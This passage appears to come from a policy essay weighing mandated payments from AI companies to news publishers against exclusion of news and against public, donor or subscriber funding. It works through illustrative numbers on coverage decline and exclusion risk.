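Losing journalists does not always reduce the information an assistant can find. If twenty sites rewrite the same press release and ten of them stop, the assistant loses nothing. The harm begins when the last reporter covering a subject leaves. This is more likely in local news, where cuts are continuing. Tobitt (2026), in *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs*, reported that Reach also proposed closing three local sites, Kent Live, Aberdeen Live and Galway Beo. An assistant can summarise a council meeting only if someone has published a recording or a report of it.

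### Whether mandated money pays for reporting

Payment would not bring back lost visits to news sites. Agarwal and Sen argue that licence fees may replace some lost advertising income, but not the chance to turn occasional visitors into subscribers. They also warn that publishers could come to depend on Google for their income. The case for a payment mandate therefore depends on whether the money keeps reporters employed.

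There is little evidence on whether payments from technology companies preserve journalism jobs. In Australia it consists mainly of what employers such as the ABC and Guardian Australia have said about the journalists they hired. Because the contracts are confidential, outsiders cannot compare what each publisher received with what it spent on news. In Canada the public knows more about how Google's C$100 million a year is divided than about what it pays for. Neither country seems to have an estimate of how many journalists would have lost their jobs without the payments.

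The formula for dividing the money affects how publishers use it. Suppose a journalist costs C$80,000 a year and brings in C$70,000 from readers and advertisers. A publisher that receives a fixed C$1 million still loses C$10,000 by keeping that journalist, so an owner who cares only about profit will cut the job. If a fund pays C$15,000 for every journalist employed, the owner gains C$5,000 by keeping the job. Canada's fund pays according to staff numbers, so it gives publishers this incentive. Australia's private deals between 2021 and 2024 generally did not have to provide it, though a publisher short of cash might still have spent the money on reporters.

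Researchers could test whether Meta's payments to Australian publishers funded reporters, because Meta stopped renewing those deals in 2024. Some publishers lost that income, while others, such as SBS, had never had it. If the payments did fund reporters, newsrooms that lost them should have shrunk more afterwards than similar ones that had never received them.

### Exclusion compared with slow decline

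A payment mandate could lead AI companies to drop news, which would remove a lot of coverage from their answers at once. Without a mandate, coverage could shrink a little every year. Which is worse depends on a few numbers that nobody knows well, but an example shows how they interact.

Suppose a country's credible reporting gives assistants 100 points of coverage. If AI companies exclude the domestic press, foreign newspapers and official sites still provide 60, so exclusion costs 40 points in every year that it lasts. If companies neither pay nor exclude, lost revenue reduces coverage by a fraction r each year, and after n years

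coverage = 100 × (1 − r)ⁿ

At r = 5%, coverage is 77 after five years and 60 after ten. It takes ten years to fall as far as it does on the first day of exclusion, and it keeps falling after that.

A payment law might prevent some of this decline, but it might also lead AI companies to exclude news. Suppose payment would prevent half of the coverage lost over ten years, but publishers would get nothing if the companies excluded news. At r = 5%, the yearly losses over the ten years add up to 238 points, so the law would prevent a loss of 119. A three-year exclusion loses 3 × 40 = 120. The law therefore does more good than harm if the chance of exclusion is below about 50%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates and for an exclusion that lasts the whole decade.

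| Yearly decline without payment | Years until coverage falls to 60 | Total points lost in ten years | Highest acceptable chance of a three-year exclusion | Highest acceptable chance of a ten-year exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 104 | 30% | 11% |
| 5% | 10 | 238 | 50% | 23% |
| 8% | 6 | 350 | 59% | 30% |

The 2% row looks closest to the evidence for large publishers. Their total traffic has fallen by only a few per cent a year, AI has caused only part of that, and subscriptions soften the effect on revenue. Small local sites may be nearer the lower rows because they have lost more of their search traffic and have fewer loyal readers to make up for it. The length of an exclusion matters as much as the rate of decline. One of Meta's two blocks lasted just over a week, and the other has lasted more than three years.

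The example also leaves out a difference that favours paying. A newspaper that closes is gone for everyone, while exclusion affects only the answers that AI users see. Anyone can still read an excluded newspaper, and a company that changes its mind can restore it to its search index within days. Exclusion may also send some readers back to newspapers' own sites, if AI answers had been replacing those visits. Damian Morgan, the president of Country Press Australia, which represents regional newspapers, said in a statement carried by Shepparton News, "Once a regional newsroom closes, there is no replacing it." He was arguing for a law that would pay his members, and new outlets do sometimes open, but rebuilding a newsroom takes longer than restoring a newspaper to an index.

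However, the assumption that payment prevents half of the decline is generous, given how little is known about how publishers spent past payments. If payment prevents only a tenth of the decline, the acceptable chance of a three-year exclusion at r = 5% falls from 50% to 17%.

Lawmakers can control the chance that AI companies exclude news, so the law's design matters more than the rate of decline. That chance may be substantial under a bargaining code, but a company that owes a charge on its revenue whether or not it uses news gains nothing by dropping it. If it dropped news for some other reason, publishers would still receive the money. This design largely removes the risk on the right-hand side of the table. The remaining question is whether the money pays for enough reporting to justify the charge.

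### Funding news without charging AI companies

Critics of payment mandates can reply that governments, charities or readers could fund journalism without restricting AI companies' access to it. An AI company would have no reason to exclude a publicly funded newspaper, since using its articles would cost nothing. Public funding also has a sound economic justification, because copyright does not protect facts. A newspaper that uncovers a scandal cannot charge everyone who benefits from knowing about it, so the market will underfund that work whether or not AI exists.

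Each alternative has problems. Governments cut budgets, and public funding has not protected local news in Britain. Ponsford (2026), in *BBC to cut local radio and regional TV news*, reported that the BBC expected to lose 90 jobs in those services. The BBC gets most of its money from a licence fee that households pay, so its cuts are not evidence of how a grant from general taxation would fare. But such a grant would have to compete with hospitals and schools for money every year, and a government could use it to reward friendly coverage. Having an independent body distribute the money by a fixed formula reduces that danger, though parliament can always change the formula.

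Rich donors and owners can also change their minds about funding news. The *Washington Post* lost a third of its staff even though its owner, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, is one of the richest people in the world. He owns it as a business, not a charity, but a town that depended on one donor for its news would face the same risk.

Subscriptions work well for national titles but badly for papers in small towns. Suppose a reporter costs $60,000 a year and a local subscription costs $100. Paying for one reporter, before any other costs, takes 600 subscribers, or 15% of households in a town with 10,000 people and 4,000 homes. Many subscribers first find a site through search, so AI answers that replace those visits make subscriptions harder to sell. Paywalls also keep out readers who cannot pay and AI systems that respect paywalls. Morgan says that AI scraping routinely gets past regional papers'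 paywalls, which would leave the papers with neither the subscriber nor a fee.

Supporters of a mandate argue that AI companies profit from journalism and should help pay for it, instead of leaving the cost to taxpayers. But a charge on AI revenue that a company owes whether or not it uses news is a tax, with the proceeds reserved for newsrooms. A government could raise the same sum from general taxation and distribute it by the same formula, and AI assistants would have the same access to news. The choice between the two depends on who should bear the cost and whether a reserved fund would survive budget cuts better than an annual grant.
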